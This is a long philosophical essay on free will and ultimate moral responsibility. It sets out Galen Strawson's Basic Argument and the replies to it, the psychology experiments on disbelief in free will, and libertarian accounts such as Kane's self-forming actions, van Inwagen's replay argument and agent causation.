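Nietzsche was much less sympathetic. In section 21 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he called being the cause of oneself a contradiction and said people want it out of pride. In his view, they want to bear the entire responsibility for their actions and to relieve God, the world, their ancestors, chance and society of any share in it. He compared them to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

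He thought that disbelief has its motives too. Later in the same section, he described people who refuse to give up their responsibility because they want to keep the credit for their merits. Others, out of self-contempt, want to be answerable for nothing and look for something else to blame. Anyone who uses motives to cast doubt on the belief in ultimate control should therefore also examine the sceptics' motives.

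Neither Nagel nor Nietzsche offered evidence about how many people have this wish. Clark's finding that people attribute more free will to other wrongdoers, but not to themselves, only partly fits Nietzsche's account. If people wanted full responsibility for their actions, they should want it for the bad ones too. The finding fits his remark about merits better, since a person might want full credit for staying silent but blame her temper when she shouts.

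### The fear of disbelief

The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks that the belief in ultimate control is false but that people are better off keeping it. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he agrees with compatibilists that, even without ultimate control, a thief who steals for profit controls what he does in a way that a kleptomaniac doesn't. But he thinks the thief's punishment is still unjust in one respect, because the thief did not choose to be the kind of person who steals.

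Smilansky gives several reasons for not dwelling on this. Societies protect innocent people from punishment because they think only the guilty deserve it, and this protection would weaken if people believed that nobody deserved anything. Someone tempted to do wrong could excuse himself in advance, knowing he could later say he couldn't help it. People would also take less pride in their achievements if they came to regard them as luck. Smilansky does not propose teaching people the illusion, because he thinks they already have it and mostly benefit from it.

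Other sceptics, such as Derk Pereboom, think people would do better without the belief, because it makes harsh punishment easier to justify and lets the well off think they deserve what they have. Both sides are predicting what would happen if people stopped believing, and psychologists have tried to test these predictions.

*The value of believing in free will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reported the first influential experiments. In the first, 30 students read either a neutral passage or the sceptical passage by Crick that Lynn and colleagues later used in Ghent. They then did arithmetic on a computer with a supposed fault that made it display the answers unless they prevented it. Those who had read Crick let more answers appear. In the second experiment, people reflected either on deterministic statements, such as that humans are "biological computers", or on neutral ones about sugar cane.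 The group given the deterministic statements cheated more for money.

Many commentators took the experiments as support for fears like Smilansky's. Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues wrote that widespread scepticism might shake the "pillars of morality". But other researchers could not reproduce the effect on cheating. One team failed in 2015. *Many Labs 5*, a later replication of the first experiment, tested whether that team had failed because the passage was hard to understand and the measure of belief was unreliable, but it did not find the effect either. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues also failed to find it in the five studies they report in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*

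Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017) even found the opposite in an experiment reported in *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*. They let participants earn a little money by giving another person electric shocks. Those who had first read a text arguing that humans are merely a bunch of neurons gave fewer shocks and took less revenge.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2023) combined 145 experiments in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*. They found that researchers can weaken people's belief in free will, but found little evidence that this changes how people behave. Individual studies had reported such changes, mostly in small samples.

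Seto replies that the experiments varied widely, and that many of them both weakened belief in free will and strengthened belief in determinism, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. These problems justify better experiments, but they don't restore support for the original result. A more serious limitation is that reading a page or two changes people's beliefs only slightly, as it did in Ghent. Smilansky worries about a society that has permanently given up the belief, and these experiments can't show what that would be like.

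The evidence on punishment is also mixed. *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) reported that a mechanistic view of human nature makes people less keen on retribution. But Genschow and colleagues found that professional judges who doubted free will did not punish less. *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016) concluded that moral judgements depend on whether people think the particular offender had a choice, not on what they believe about free will in general.

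Even if disbelief is harmless, people may fear it, and this could make them cling to the belief. In an experiment in *Forget the Folk* (2019), by Clark, Bo Winegard and Roy Baumeister, all the participants read the same account of how other primates think and reason. Only the last sentence differed, by a word or two, so that some read that the evidence supported human free will and others that it counted against it. Participants believed in human free will equally strongly either way, but they judged the same evidence about primates differently depending on what the last sentence concluded about humans. Clark and colleagues infer that people want to preserve their belief in free will. Participants might also have assumed, without any such desire, that an argument against something so obvious must have a flaw.

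## The argument that no one can create their own character

Whether anyone could have ultimate control does not depend on whether people want it or fear what others would do if they stopped believing in it. The British philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody could have it. He published this argument, which he calls the Basic Argument, in a 1986 book and restated it in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) and *The Bounds of Freedom* (2002).

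Strawson's argument is about a strong, or ultimate, kind of moral responsibility. People have it if it at least makes sense to suppose that endless torment in hell could be a just punishment for some of them and endless bliss in heaven a just reward for others. People can understand this idea without believing in hell, and many atheists have thought themselves responsible in this way. Strawson also defines it without heaven and hell, as the kind of desert that could make a punishment fair even if punishing did no good. Anna could deserve this kind of credit for her silence only if it was entirely up to her.

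### The short form and the regress

The short form has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People do what they do, in the situation they are in, because of how they are.
2. If that is so, a person is ultimately responsible for what she does only if she is ultimately responsible for how she is.
3. Nobody can be ultimately responsible for how she is.
4. So nobody can be ultimately responsible for what she does.

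"How she is" means how she is mentally, in the respects that matter to the act, so the argument doesn't require Anna to be responsible for her height. She kept quiet because she values her friends, dislikes herself after a quarrel, and has time to count before she loses her temper. If she isn't responsible for any of that, it is hard to see how she could be ultimately responsible for keeping quiet.

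The third premise needs a defence, since adults do shape themselves. The longer form provides one:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for the act, she must be ultimately responsible for the mental features behind it.
3. To be ultimately responsible for those features, she must have chosen them, consciously and deliberately, and the choice must have worked.
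4. She could choose them only if she already had principles to choose by, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. To be ultimately responsible for that choice, she must be ultimately responsible for those principles, so she must have chosen them too.
6. She could choose those only by still earlier principles, which she must also have chosen, and so on.
7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices.
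8. So nobody is ultimately responsible for how she is, or for what she does.

Anna looks like a counterexample, because she worked on her character. After the quarrel that cost her a friend, she spent a year trying to become slower to anger. She kept a diary of what set her off, practised counting to ten during arguments with her brother, and apologised whenever she lost her temper. This worked to some extent, so at the meeting she acted from a character that she had partly made on purpose.

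Strawson does not deny any of this. He says people can change themselves, though North Americans tend to exaggerate how much and Europeans perhaps underestimate it. But he would ask why Anna began that year, why she chose the method she did, and why it worked as well as it did. She began because losing a friend hurt her more than losing an argument. She chose counting because a teacher had drilled it into her. She kept going because she is stubborn, whereas her brother made the same resolution and dropped it within a week. Anna already had these traits when the year began, so her efforts that year cannot explain them.

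Some of her wants and habits may have come from earlier efforts to change herself. Perhaps she decided at fifteen to take friendship more seriously. But she decided this as a fifteen-year-old with a particular mother and temperament. If we go back far enough, we reach her first attempt to change herself, which she made with wants and habits she had not chosen.

Anna would not have created her own character even if she had looked it over, seen that she could change it, and left it as it was. Strawson counts this as a limiting case of choosing one's character, but she would still have judged it by standards she already had.

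Even living forever would not make a person ultimately responsible for her character. Ultimate responsibility requires a first act by which she creates herself, and according to the argument no such act is possible. Kershnar and Kelly, in *Responsibility-Foundation*, compare responsibility with value. If each thing in a series is valuable only because it leads to the next, nothing in the series is valuable, even if the series is endless. For example, coupons that can be exchanged only for more coupons are worthless, however many there are.

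Kershnar and Kelly then look for something that could make a person responsible by itself. They consider and reject her mental make-up and her decisions. To test mental make-up, they imagine an adult created from nothing a moment ago. They think she is not to blame for the first thing she does, whatever her abilities, because she isn't responsible for her psychology. This won't persuade people who think that understanding moral reasons and being able to act on them is enough for responsibility. Those people would blame a newly made adult who knowingly hurts someone.

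### Why determinism makes no difference

Van Inwagen's consequence argument assumes that determinism is true, but the Basic Argument does not. Suppose that determinism is false, and that on the evening after the quarrel a chance event in Anna's brain led her to make her promise instead of going to bed. Without that event, she would not have made her year of effort, and she might have shouted at the meeting. Her character would then not result entirely from her temperament and upbringing. But she had no more control over the chance event than over her upbringing, so she was simply lucky.

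Libertarians reply that an undetermined choice need not be luck. Robert Kane thinks people partly shape their own characters when they struggle between conflicting motives and the outcome is undetermined. Defenders of agent causation think the person herself can settle what her character leaves open.

Libertarians disagree with Strawson partly about the word "because" in his first premise. In one version of the argument, he says that what people intentionally do "flows necessarily from how they are", which a libertarian will deny. It is much harder to deny that people act as they do because of how they are, since a silence that had nothing to do with what Anna is like would hardly be hers. Strawson needs only this weaker claim, provided that whatever her character leaves open is left to chance. Libertarians have to show that what her character leaves open could be up to her.

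Strawson thinks people resist his conclusion mainly because of how it feels to choose. He describes someone about to spend her last ten pounds on a cake when she sees a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. It seems obvious to her that what she does next is entirely up to her, and it would still seem obvious if she believed in determinism or even accepted the Basic Argument. Being fully aware that she faces a choice seems enough to make her responsible for it, wherever her character came from. He thinks this conviction is mistaken, because the reasons she ends up acting on still depend on what she is like.

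He adds that hardly anyone with this conviction has thought that it requires creating oneself. If he is right, belief in ultimate responsibility doesn't come from a belief that people create their own characters, and people see the need for self-creation only when they reflect on what their conviction implies.

People might also suppose that a deeper self considers what their character inclines them to do and then decides independently, like the queen with her ministers in Knobe's analogy. Strawson asks why this self decides as it does. If it decides because of its own nature, it did not choose that nature, and the regress starts again. If nothing about it explains the decision, the decision looks like chance. So the self of the transcendence vision would not have ultimate control even if it existed, unless some libertarian account of its power to decide succeeds.

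### Schopenhauer and other forerunners

Strawson doesn't claim the argument is new. People usually quote the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer as saying that a man can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills. This paraphrases an idea in his essay on the freedom of the will, which won a Norwegian prize in 1839. He considers someone who thinks she is free because she can do what she wills, and asks whether she can also will what she wills. If she says yes, he can ask whether she can will what she wills to will, and so on without end.

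Schopenhauer also imagined a man who thinks, at six in the evening, that he could take a walk, go to the theatre or leave town and never return, but that he is going home to his wife just as freely. He compared the man to water in a pond that thinks it could make high waves or rush downhill but is choosing to lie still.

Like Strawson, Schopenhauer thought that what people do follows from what they are. But he still believed that people are responsible for what they do, so he concluded that they must be free in what they are, in some way that lies outside time and ordinary experience. He took this idea from Kant, who thought that a person could be neither good nor evil unless he had made himself so. Because Kant believed that people are responsible, he inferred that they create their own characters.

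Strawson also quotes others who thought that people choose their own characters. Jean-Paul Sartre spoke of "the choice that each man makes of his personality", and John Patten, a British education minister, thought it self-evident that people choose, as they grow up, whether to be good or bad. Strawson suspects that such people start out certain that they are responsible for their actions. They then see that this requires being responsible for their characters, and conclude that they must be responsible for those too.

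Nietzsche, whose attack on the idea of a self-caused person Strawson quotes at length, ran the inference the other way.

### Responsibility for everything behind an act

Few critics dispute that Anna acts as she does because of how she is, but most reject the claim that she must therefore be responsible for how she is (the character premise).

John Martin Fischer, the compatibilist who asks whether an agent responds to reasons, suspects that the premise rests on a demand for "total control". Anna would have total control over her silence only if she controlled every factor it depended on, including whether the sun went out or a meteorite destroyed the earth. Nobody thinks she has to control the sun to deserve credit. Alfred Mele likewise thinks that Strawson asks for more than responsibility ordinarily requires.

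Michael Istvan, who defended Strawson in 2011, replied that the argument requires Anna to be responsible only for the part of her mind that explains her silence, not to have total control. The philosopher Robert Hartman, who rejects Strawson's conclusion in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (2018), thinks Istvan is right about this.

But Istvan's reply leaves the premise in need of other support. Its defenders must explain why it matters that Anna had no control over the origin of her values if it doesn't matter that she has no control over the sun. The obvious answer is that her values, unlike the sun, are her reasons for acting. Istvan also argues, against Mele and the philosopher Randolph Clarke, that it is absurd to hold someone responsible for an act when nothing that contributed to it was up to her.

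But "up to her" can mean two things. Many of the factors behind Anna's silence, including her promise and her year of practice, were up to her in the everyday sense, though none was in the ultimate sense. Mele and Clarke can agree that it would be absurd to credit Anna if nothing had been up to her in the everyday sense, and still deny that credit requires anything more.

Fischer has also used the argument in reverse, a move philosophers associate with G. E. Moore. He finds it more plausible that people can be responsible than that the character premise is true, so he rejects the premise. Someone who finds the premise more plausible can keep it and give up the belief that people can be responsible. Strawson reports that only two of the students he had discussed the argument with over fifteen years rejected it, although the students heard it from its author.

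### What common sense requires

Strawson thinks that people ordinarily accept the character premise without fully realizing it. They tend to feel answerable for what they are like, even though they can't remember choosing it. They may experience one trait, such as a sudden cruel impulse, as alien, but only because they identify with most of their other traits.

Hartman replies that ordinary thought also contradicts the premise, and he draws on the debate about moral luck, which is luck that affects how much praise or blame a person deserves. Suppose two citizens would both freely help a beggar if they had been brought up well, but only one of them was, and only she helps. People praise her more, so they accept that a person can earn praise by acting from a character she owes to luck. But people also believe that nobody should get credit or blame for what was outside their control, which seems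 to support the character premise. Hartman concludes that common sense can't settle the matter in Strawson's favor.

Hartman then argues that the premise isn't part of common sense. People think that a person is responsible only for what is within her control, but they don't think she loses control of something whenever outside factors contribute to it. They may also agree that responsible people must in some sense have made themselves, but they don't mean that anyone consciously chose the desires she acts on, using principles she had also chosen. So, he concludes, the premise is either false of the responsibility people think they have, or true of a kind they never thought they had.

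The second possibility damages Strawson's argument less than it seems to, because people can hold a belief without seeing what it requires. For example, someone may be sure that a map is accurate without having noticed that two of its distances can't both be right. Hartman needs to show that people who saw the conflict would give up the requirement rather than their belief in ultimate responsibility. He offers an argument about what an open-minded person would say, but he has no survey to support it.

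There is a little evidence about how people judge someone who plainly did not create his own character. The philosopher Susan Wolf invented JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father and later has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. Wolf doubted that he is responsible. David Faraci and David Shoemaker asked members of the public, and most thought his upbringing reduced his blame but did not remove it. This supports Hartman, because if people took the character premise for granted, they should excuse JoJo completely. But blame can mean many things, and people may think that even JoJo partly shaped his own character.

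Hartman also uses cases like JoJo's to explain why the premise is attractive. Philosophers who think about unchosen character tend to think first of people damaged by abuse, conditioning or mental illness. Hartman discusses Robert Harris, a double murderer whose parents abused him throughout his childhood. It is natural to think that Harris is not fully to blame, and then to conclude that *any* unchosen character undermines responsibility.

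Hartman thinks this generalises too far. Harris's childhood damaged his ability to see what mattered morally and to act on it, while Anna's gave her that ability. Nobody could have chosen to acquire it, since choosing responsibly already requires it. Other unchosen traits, such as a taste for green curry, neither help nor harm this ability.

A defender of Strawson can answer that Anna's good upbringing was luck too. If Harris is excused because he couldn't help what he became, then Anna can't take ultimate credit for what she became. Hartman would say that Harris is excused because he lacked an ability, not because he never chose his character. The two explanations fit the case equally well. Hartman acknowledges that explaining why the premise is appealing doesn't show that it's false.

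Mickelson (2019), in *Free Will, Self-Creation, and the Paradox of Moral Luck*, starts from the same conflict in common sense but takes the opposite side. She thinks that responsibility requires people to be the genuine sources of their actions, that they generally assume they are, and that there is no coherent account of what this would involve. She also suggests that the dispute about determinism is really about luck in a person's character. If so, deterministic laws don't in themselves undermine responsibility, and stories about determined universes disturb people because they make it obvious that nobody created themselves.

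### Whether responsibility can grow

If responsibility can't be there from the beginning, perhaps it develops gradually. Hartman, who cites Mele in support, thinks this is the ordinary view. A four-year-old who snatches a toy understands a little of why that is wrong and can hold back a little, so she is slightly responsible. Such acts help to shape her character, which makes her slightly responsible for what she is like. This makes her more responsible for what she does next, and eventually she is as responsible as any adult. On this account, her first small amount of responsibility comes from her ability to respond to reasons, so it doesn't require any earlier responsibility.

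Dennett made a similar point with a joke argument that there have never been any mammals, which Vallicella sets out in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*. It assumes that every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there had been even one mammal, there would have been infinitely many. But there have been only finitely many, so there have been none. In fact there are mammals, and they evolved by small steps from animals that were not mammals. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett says that a person's choices are up to her because recent choices that led to them were up to her, and so on, "not to infinity, but far enough back".

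Vallicella objects that he can see which premise of the joke argument is false, but not which premise of the consequence argument Dennett means to reject. The comparison works better against the Basic Argument, where the matching premise is easy to find. The joke's premise that every mammal has a mammal for a mother corresponds to the premise that every responsible act comes from a character the person was already responsible for, and a critic can reject both.

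But biologists can name the traits that the ancestors of mammals gained, such as hair and milk, and each one brought them closer to being mammals. As Anna grows up, she gains understanding, patience and the ability to judge her own motives. These make her more responsible in the everyday sense, but they bring her no closer to having chosen her character from the ground up. Kershnar and Kelly similarly argue that if a person can't become responsible through one cycle in which her psychology leads to a decision and the decision changes her psychology, she can't become responsible through many.

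That argument is too strong if it covers every kind of responsibility, since many cycles together could produce what one cannot, just as many grains can make a heap. It is much more convincing about ultimate responsibility, which requires an uncaused beginning that no number of cycles would provide.

### Whether self-creation would be worth having

In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Klemick asks what it would be like to have the power that Strawson says people lack. Someone who had chosen all her values would have had to choose at least one without relying on any other. Before that choice, she would have been a bare subject of experience with no wants or loyalties.

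Suppose that Anna began this way and had to choose between a calm and a fierce character. She wouldn't yet care about friends, so keeping them couldn't be her reason to prefer the calm one. Klemick doubts that she could choose at all, and sees no reason to think she would choose well. The philosopher R. E. Hobart made a related point in 1934. If someone created her own "original character" and it was good, praising her for creating it would credit her with an earlier good character, so the one she created would not be original.

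Klemick then makes the power more attractive by supposing that the bare self knows the moral reasons that apply to everyone. Even then, the self couldn't sensibly decide whom to marry. It would have to choose by working out who would benefit most from its loyalty. But people ought to marry because they love someone in particular, and that love comes from the life they have led.

The other sort of self-creation is what Anna did during her year. Klemick, drawing on the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, describes how people find themselves with conflicting wants, act on some of them, and so make those more fully their own. They also try to put into words what matters most to them, which can change what matters. When Anna wrote in her diary that she would rather be a good friend than a witty one, she reported a preference and also strengthened it. Klemick admits that some people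 never overcome their worst traits in this way, but thinks this kind of self-creation gives people more of what they want from being moral agents than total self-creation would.

Klemick also claims that neither values nor actions come first, because each depends on earlier instances of the other. That can't be true throughout a human life, because a newborn's hunger and temperament don't result from anything the child has done. So Klemick gives a good reason to prefer ordinary self-shaping to the impossible kind, but does not stop the regress.

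The argument also doesn't refute Strawson's claim that people believe in ultimate responsibility, though Klemick thinks it does. People can believe that blame requires a power without having thought about what it would be like to have it. Perhaps if they did think about it, as Dennett recommends, they would stop minding that they lack it. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he wrote that if the ideal of freedom is self-contradictory, "we should hardly feel bereft" to learn that we can't have it.

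Strawson agrees that the ideal is self-contradictory but thinks it still has meaning. People know that a round square is impossible because they understand what it would have to be. In the same way, they can understand ultimate responsibility well enough to believe in it, and be disappointed when they learn it is impossible.

### No ultimate control, or no responsibility at all

The Basic Argument denies only ultimate responsibility, though it is often taken to show that nobody is responsible for anything. Strawson encourages this misreading when he writes that punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the natural colour of their hair. He means that neither punishment is *ultimately* just. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, he accepts that there is an important sense, the compatibilist one, in which normal, self-conscious adults can be fully responsible for what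 they do when they are not acting under compulsion. Anna is responsible for her silence in this sense, and her colleague for his insult.

Strawson's more controversial claim is that this isn't enough for people to deserve praise or blame without qualification. The short form of the argument concludes only that nobody is ultimately responsible, so he also needs the premise that unqualified desert requires ultimate responsibility. His critics question the need for the word "ultimate" and say that a normal adult who knowingly does wrong simply deserves blame. He replies that this leaves out what most people mean by desert, and adds, "We may have reached the end of argument."

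Derk Pereboom calls the desert in dispute "basic desert", which the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes as the sense in which people would truly deserve blame or praise. If the argument is sound, Anna's colleague did not make himself, all the way back, the kind of man who insults people in meetings. If Strawson's further premise is also true, he does not deserve to feel bad about it when his feeling bad would do nobody any good, but the argument gives compatibilists little reason to accept that premise. The argument does not count against the view that he should apologise, or that his employer may warn him not to do it again.

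Dennett cares most about the last question. In the *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), he debated the philosopher Bruce Waller, who wants to abolish moral responsibility, and Tom Clark, who runs a website on naturalism. Dennett accepted that naturalism rules out ultimate responsibility, but called it a "puffed up notion" that fair praise and blame don't require. He defended punishment by its results, much as one might defend football penalties because they make the game possible. He also wanted to keep saying that wrongdoers get their just deserts, partly because he believed that doubting free will encourages bad behaviour. He cited the cheating experiments by Vohs and Schooler, which later researchers could not reproduce.

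Clark agreed that society needs to hold people to account, but thought talk of just deserts is misleading because it suggests that an offender's suffering is good in itself and lets people who have been lucky in life think they have earned all they have. Dennett answered that calls to abolish moral responsibility distract from reforms he considered urgent, such as much shorter prison sentences.

They disagreed about which words and policies would do the most good, but neither believed in ultimate control. Dennett's defence of blame therefore doesn't support the belief that people create their own characters, because he defends only the kind of responsibility that Anna would have if she had not created hers.

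## Chance and agent causation as sources of ultimate control

Dennett could give up ultimate control because he thought fair praise and blame don't require it. Libertarians think fair praise and blame do require ultimate control, and that people sometimes have it, so they must find a fault in the Basic Argument. To stop its regress, they must show that a choice can be fully Anna's own even though she did not choose to be the person who made it.

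### Choices that form a character

Robert Kane accepts more of this reasoning than most of Strawson's critics do. He thinks a person is ultimately responsible for an action only if she is responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive for it. If Anna's character guaranteed her silence at the meeting, she is ultimately responsible for that silence only if she is at least partly responsible for her character, through past voluntary choices.

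The same condition applies to those earlier choices. But if one of them had no sufficient cause or motive, she doesn't have to be responsible for anything further back, and the series can end there. Kane calls such choices "self-forming actions". They have to be undetermined, so he thinks determinism rules out ultimate responsibility. They can also be rare. Anna may have been unable to speak up at the meeting and still be ultimately responsible for keeping quiet, if a self-forming action helped to make her that way.

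Strawson requires Anna to be responsible for whatever in her mind explains her act, while Kane requires this only for whatever guarantees the act. Suppose that on the evening after the quarrel, Anna wanted to keep her friends and thought she ought to control her temper. She was also proud of her sharp tongue, and half believed her friend had deserved it. All these motives came from her temperament and upbringing. But if they left open whether she would promise to change, Kane's condition doesn't require her to have chosen them.

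In Kane's model of such an evening, two networks of neurons compete in Anna's brain, one carrying her reasons for making the promise and the other her reasons for going to bed unrepentant. The conflict makes her brain sensitive to tiny undetermined events in its neurons, and each network produces noise that interferes with the other. She decides when one network reaches a threshold.

Kane argues that people can be responsible for undetermined results. In his example, an angry husband swings his arm down on his wife's glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves could make the blow too weak to break it. If the table breaks, he can hardly blame chance, because he was trying to break it and succeeded.

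The husband wanted only to break the table, so if it had survived, that would have been chance. Anna, though, has to be responsible whether or not she makes the promise, so Kane supposes that she is trying to make it and to refuse at the same time. Whichever she does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections to the idea that people try to make two incompatible choices at once. People try to make up their minds, but it is unclear what it would mean to try to make one particular choice. Trying to make both choices also seems irrational.

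A more serious problem is that the husband is responsible for the broken table only if he freely tried to break it. Anna is likewise responsible for her choice only if her two efforts were free. Kane says she is responsible for these efforts because her earlier free choices influenced them and because she endorses the choice that results. But endorsing a choice afterwards can't make her responsible for the effort that led to it, and she made no free choices before her first self-forming action.

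Kane and Alfred Mele reply that responsibility can grow from small beginnings in childhood. But a small amount of ultimate responsibility is as hard to explain as a large amount.

### A thousand replays

Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, devised the best-known thought experiment about whether an undetermined choice is under anyone's control. His paper *Ginet's Principle* (2025) is named after the philosopher Carl Ginet's idea that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past". On this idea, Anna could have answered back only if she could have added doing so to exactly the past she had. In van Inwagen's thought experiment, a person chooses again and again, each time with the same past.

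Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes the version of this thought experiment that van Inwagen published in 2000, in which a woman called Alice either lies or tells the truth. In Anna's version, God returns the universe a thousand times to the moment just before she decides whether to stay silent. Each time, she has heard the same insult, feels the same anger and remembers the same promise, and every neuron is in the same state. She stays silent in about 700 of the replays and answers back in the rest. If the chance of silence is 0.7 each time, the number of silent replays will fall between about 670 and 730 in nineteen out of twenty such experiments. A coin weighted to land heads seven times in ten would produce the same kind of record.

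Anna's character explains why she keeps quiet in 700 replays when her brother might keep quiet in only 150. But suppose she keeps quiet in replay 412 and shouts in replay 413. Until she decides, everything about her is the same in both, including her motives and how hard she is trying. So nothing about her before the decision explains why she keeps quiet in one and shouts in the other.

Speaks (2009) sets out the argument in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*. To someone waiting for replay 5,087 to begin, it seems random whether Alice will lie. Nothing distinguishes that replay from the original event, so the original must have been random too. God's later replays could not have made it random, so it would have been random without them. If it was random whether Alice lied, she did not lie freely.

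The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 700. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, lists three results that an observer might see, in which the proportion settles somewhere between 0 and 1, is exactly 0 or 1, or never settles. Peped objects that van Inwagen wrongly treats open possibilities as if they had definite probabilities. But even without definite probabilities, two replays could start identically and end differently, so the question about replays 412 and 413 would remain.

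The American philosopher Laura Ekstrom thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "chance". An event may be a matter of chance because its probability was less than 1 just before it happened, or because it happened without intention or purpose. Anna's silence was a matter of chance only in the first sense, since she kept quiet on purpose and for a reason. Ekstrom denies that chance in the first sense rules out freedom.

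In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo imagines that Clara can accept a bet by turning a key on a machine, which then lights a red or a white lamp at random. Nobody thinks it is up to Clara which lamp lights. Scientists have hidden a device in her head that works half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her brain just before she decides whether to turn the key, making both choices equally likely. If it fails, she decides by her own deliberation, which happens to leave both choices equally likely too. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain why an undetermined choice is more up to Clara than the lamp is.

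When the device fails, Clara's own reasons determine the odds. This is a good reason to regard the choice as hers, but it doesn't give her any more control over which of two equally likely choices she makes.

Mele replies that people can shape their own odds. Before Anna's year of practice, she might have kept quiet in only 400 replays out of a thousand, and she can take credit for raising the number to 700. This seems right, and it is a good description of how people improve. But God could also replay the evening when she decided to begin that year. If she makes the promise in half of those replays and goes to bed in the other half, her credit for the year depends on a decision that is open to the same objection.

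One of Kane's two replies is that Anna's effort is indeterminate, like the position of a particle, so it makes no sense to say that she makes exactly the same effort in two replays. Mele and the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji answer that the objection needs only replays that are as similar as possible.

Kane also points out that Anna does something on purpose in every replay. The philosopher Mark Balaguer says the same about Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York. However often the decision is replayed, Ralph is the one who makes it. This shows that the outcome is not like a twitch. But Anna makes both efforts in every replay, so her trying can't explain why one effort succeeded in replay 412 and the other in replay 413.

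### The disappearing agent

In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Derk Pereboom argues against event-causal libertarianism, the view that only events and states cause free decisions, without determining them. He thinks luck isn't the view's main problem. He applies the disappearing agent objection to Kane, although Kane now rejects the event-causal label.

On this view, the causes of Anna's decision on the evening after the quarrel are events such as her wanting to keep her friends and her remembering what she said. If her motives for and against making the promise are equally strong, these events leave both decisions equally likely. Since there are no other causes, nothing settles which decision occurs. Anna can't settle it, because on this view she has no role beyond the events that involve her. Pereboom uses equally strong motives to make the problem clear,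 but he thinks it also arises when one decision is more likely than the other.

Pereboom uses "settling" which decision occurs to mean determining which one occurs and making the difference between them. Randolph Clarke replies that making a decision settles the matter. Once Anna has made the promise, it is settled that she made it, and she is the one who did. Pereboom answers that settling is a kind of control, that event-causal libertarians think control consists in causing things, and that a decision doesn't cause itself to occur.

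Mele replies that Sam, a basketball player, sinks free throws, and that Sam's intentions and skills don't. Pereboom accepts this way of speaking. But if all causes are events, Sam sinks a shot only in the sense that events involving him cause the ball to go in.

Others identify the person with a special part of her mind. For David Velleman, that part is the desire to act on the best reasons, and for Ekstrom it is the preferences a person has formed by reflecting on what is good. Pereboom objects that a desire to act on the best reasons can't settle a choice when the reasons for each option are equally good. A person's reflective preferences could also be balanced, which would leave her "meta-torn".

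Pereboom's account of settling may be too broad to support his argument. He wants people in a determined world to be able to settle things, so he says a person settles whether an action occurs if her reasons cause it and their absence would not have caused it. But Anna's undetermined promise seems to meet this condition too, because her wish to keep her friends caused it and the absence of that wish would not have. Pereboom could reply that this settles only *whether* she promises, and that settling *which* of two decisions occurs requires more. But if settling which decision occurs requires causes that leave no other outcome possible, the theory he is attacking fails by definition.

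Ginet avoids the objection by denying that control requires causing anything. In his view, a free decision has no cause, and it is an action because the person feels as if she is making it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone else could produce an event with this feeling by stimulating a person's brain, and that event would hardly be something she did.

Pereboom once argued that indeterminism couldn't give people any control that they would lack in a determined world, because it merely loosens the causes. Christopher Franklin has persuaded him that this was a mistake. If a person herself can cause a decision, then removing whatever determined her to cause it might give her a new kind of control.

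### The person as cause

Defenders of agent causation say that the person herself causes her free choices. In 1788, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote that a free person has power over what she wills and is the cause of it. Roderick Chisholm revived this view in the 1960s. He borrowed Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. Chisholm argued that an event in the man's brain makes his hand move, and that if the man acts freely, he himself causes that event. He called such a person a "prime mover unmoved", a traditional philosophical description of God.

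People often say that a thing, such as the sun, causes sunburn, but most philosophers think this causing consists entirely in events, such as radiation reaching the skin. Defenders of agent causation deny that Anna's causing her decision consists entirely in events. They also think that a person cannot be an effect, although events in her life can be. If Anna causes her decision and nothing determines her to cause it, the explanation of her silence stops at Anna. Thad Botham argues in *Free Will: Agent-Causation Revisited* that only agent causation makes a person the ultimate source of her acts, and that Kane's theory does not.

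But if Anna causes her decision and her reasons don't, it is unclear how her reasons explain it. Timothy O'Connor answers that her wish to keep her friends explains her silence if she already had the wish, believed that keeping quiet would help to satisfy it, and caused an intention to keep quiet *in order to* satisfy it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that other explanations don't work this way. If a drought explains why a flash of lightning started a fire, it does so because the dry brush helped bring about the fire, not because the fire had some special feature. People also make decisions for so many reasons that their intentions are unlikely to refer to all of them.

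Clarke therefore treats both the person and her reasons as causes. In Anna's case, her reasons would make silence likely without guaranteeing it, and by a law of nature, neither silence nor a retort would follow unless she caused it. This explains the role of reasons better than O'Connor's account does. But philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds of causation can be combined, and the more her reasons explain her choice, the less is left for Anna herself to contribute.

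Van Inwagen doesn't think agent causation adds any control. In 2004 he repeated the replay thought experiment with a woman called Marie, who agent-causes the crucial event in her brain in 30% of the replays. Similarly, Anna would cause her silence in about 700 replays and her retort in the rest. Nothing before the moment of decision would distinguish the two groups, so what she will cause in the next replay still looks like a matter of chance.

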